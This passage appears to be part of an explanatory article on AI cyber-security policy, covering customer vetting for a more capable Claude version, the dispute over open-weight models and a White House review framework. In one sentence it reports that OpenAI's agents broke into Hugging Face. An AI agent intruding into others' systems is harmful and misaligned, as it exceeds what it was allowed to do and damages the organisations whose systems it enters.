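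The two versions of Claude weaken the claim that a developer can't take context into account. Code that exploits a flaw in Firefox helps both defenders and attackers, so a filter can't tell their requests apart from the text alone. Anthropic checks the customer first and then decides which safeguards to use. This works for a few thousand organisations with a reason to apply, but it would not work for every firm that wants to make phone calls, because the developer would have to inspect each firm's contact list.

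The two camps disagree most about open weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. He argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls that argument overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

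Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company can install a new defence much faster than a hospital. The White House has so far avoided the question. According to The Next Web, its voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, so it covers only models that their developers could still withdraw.
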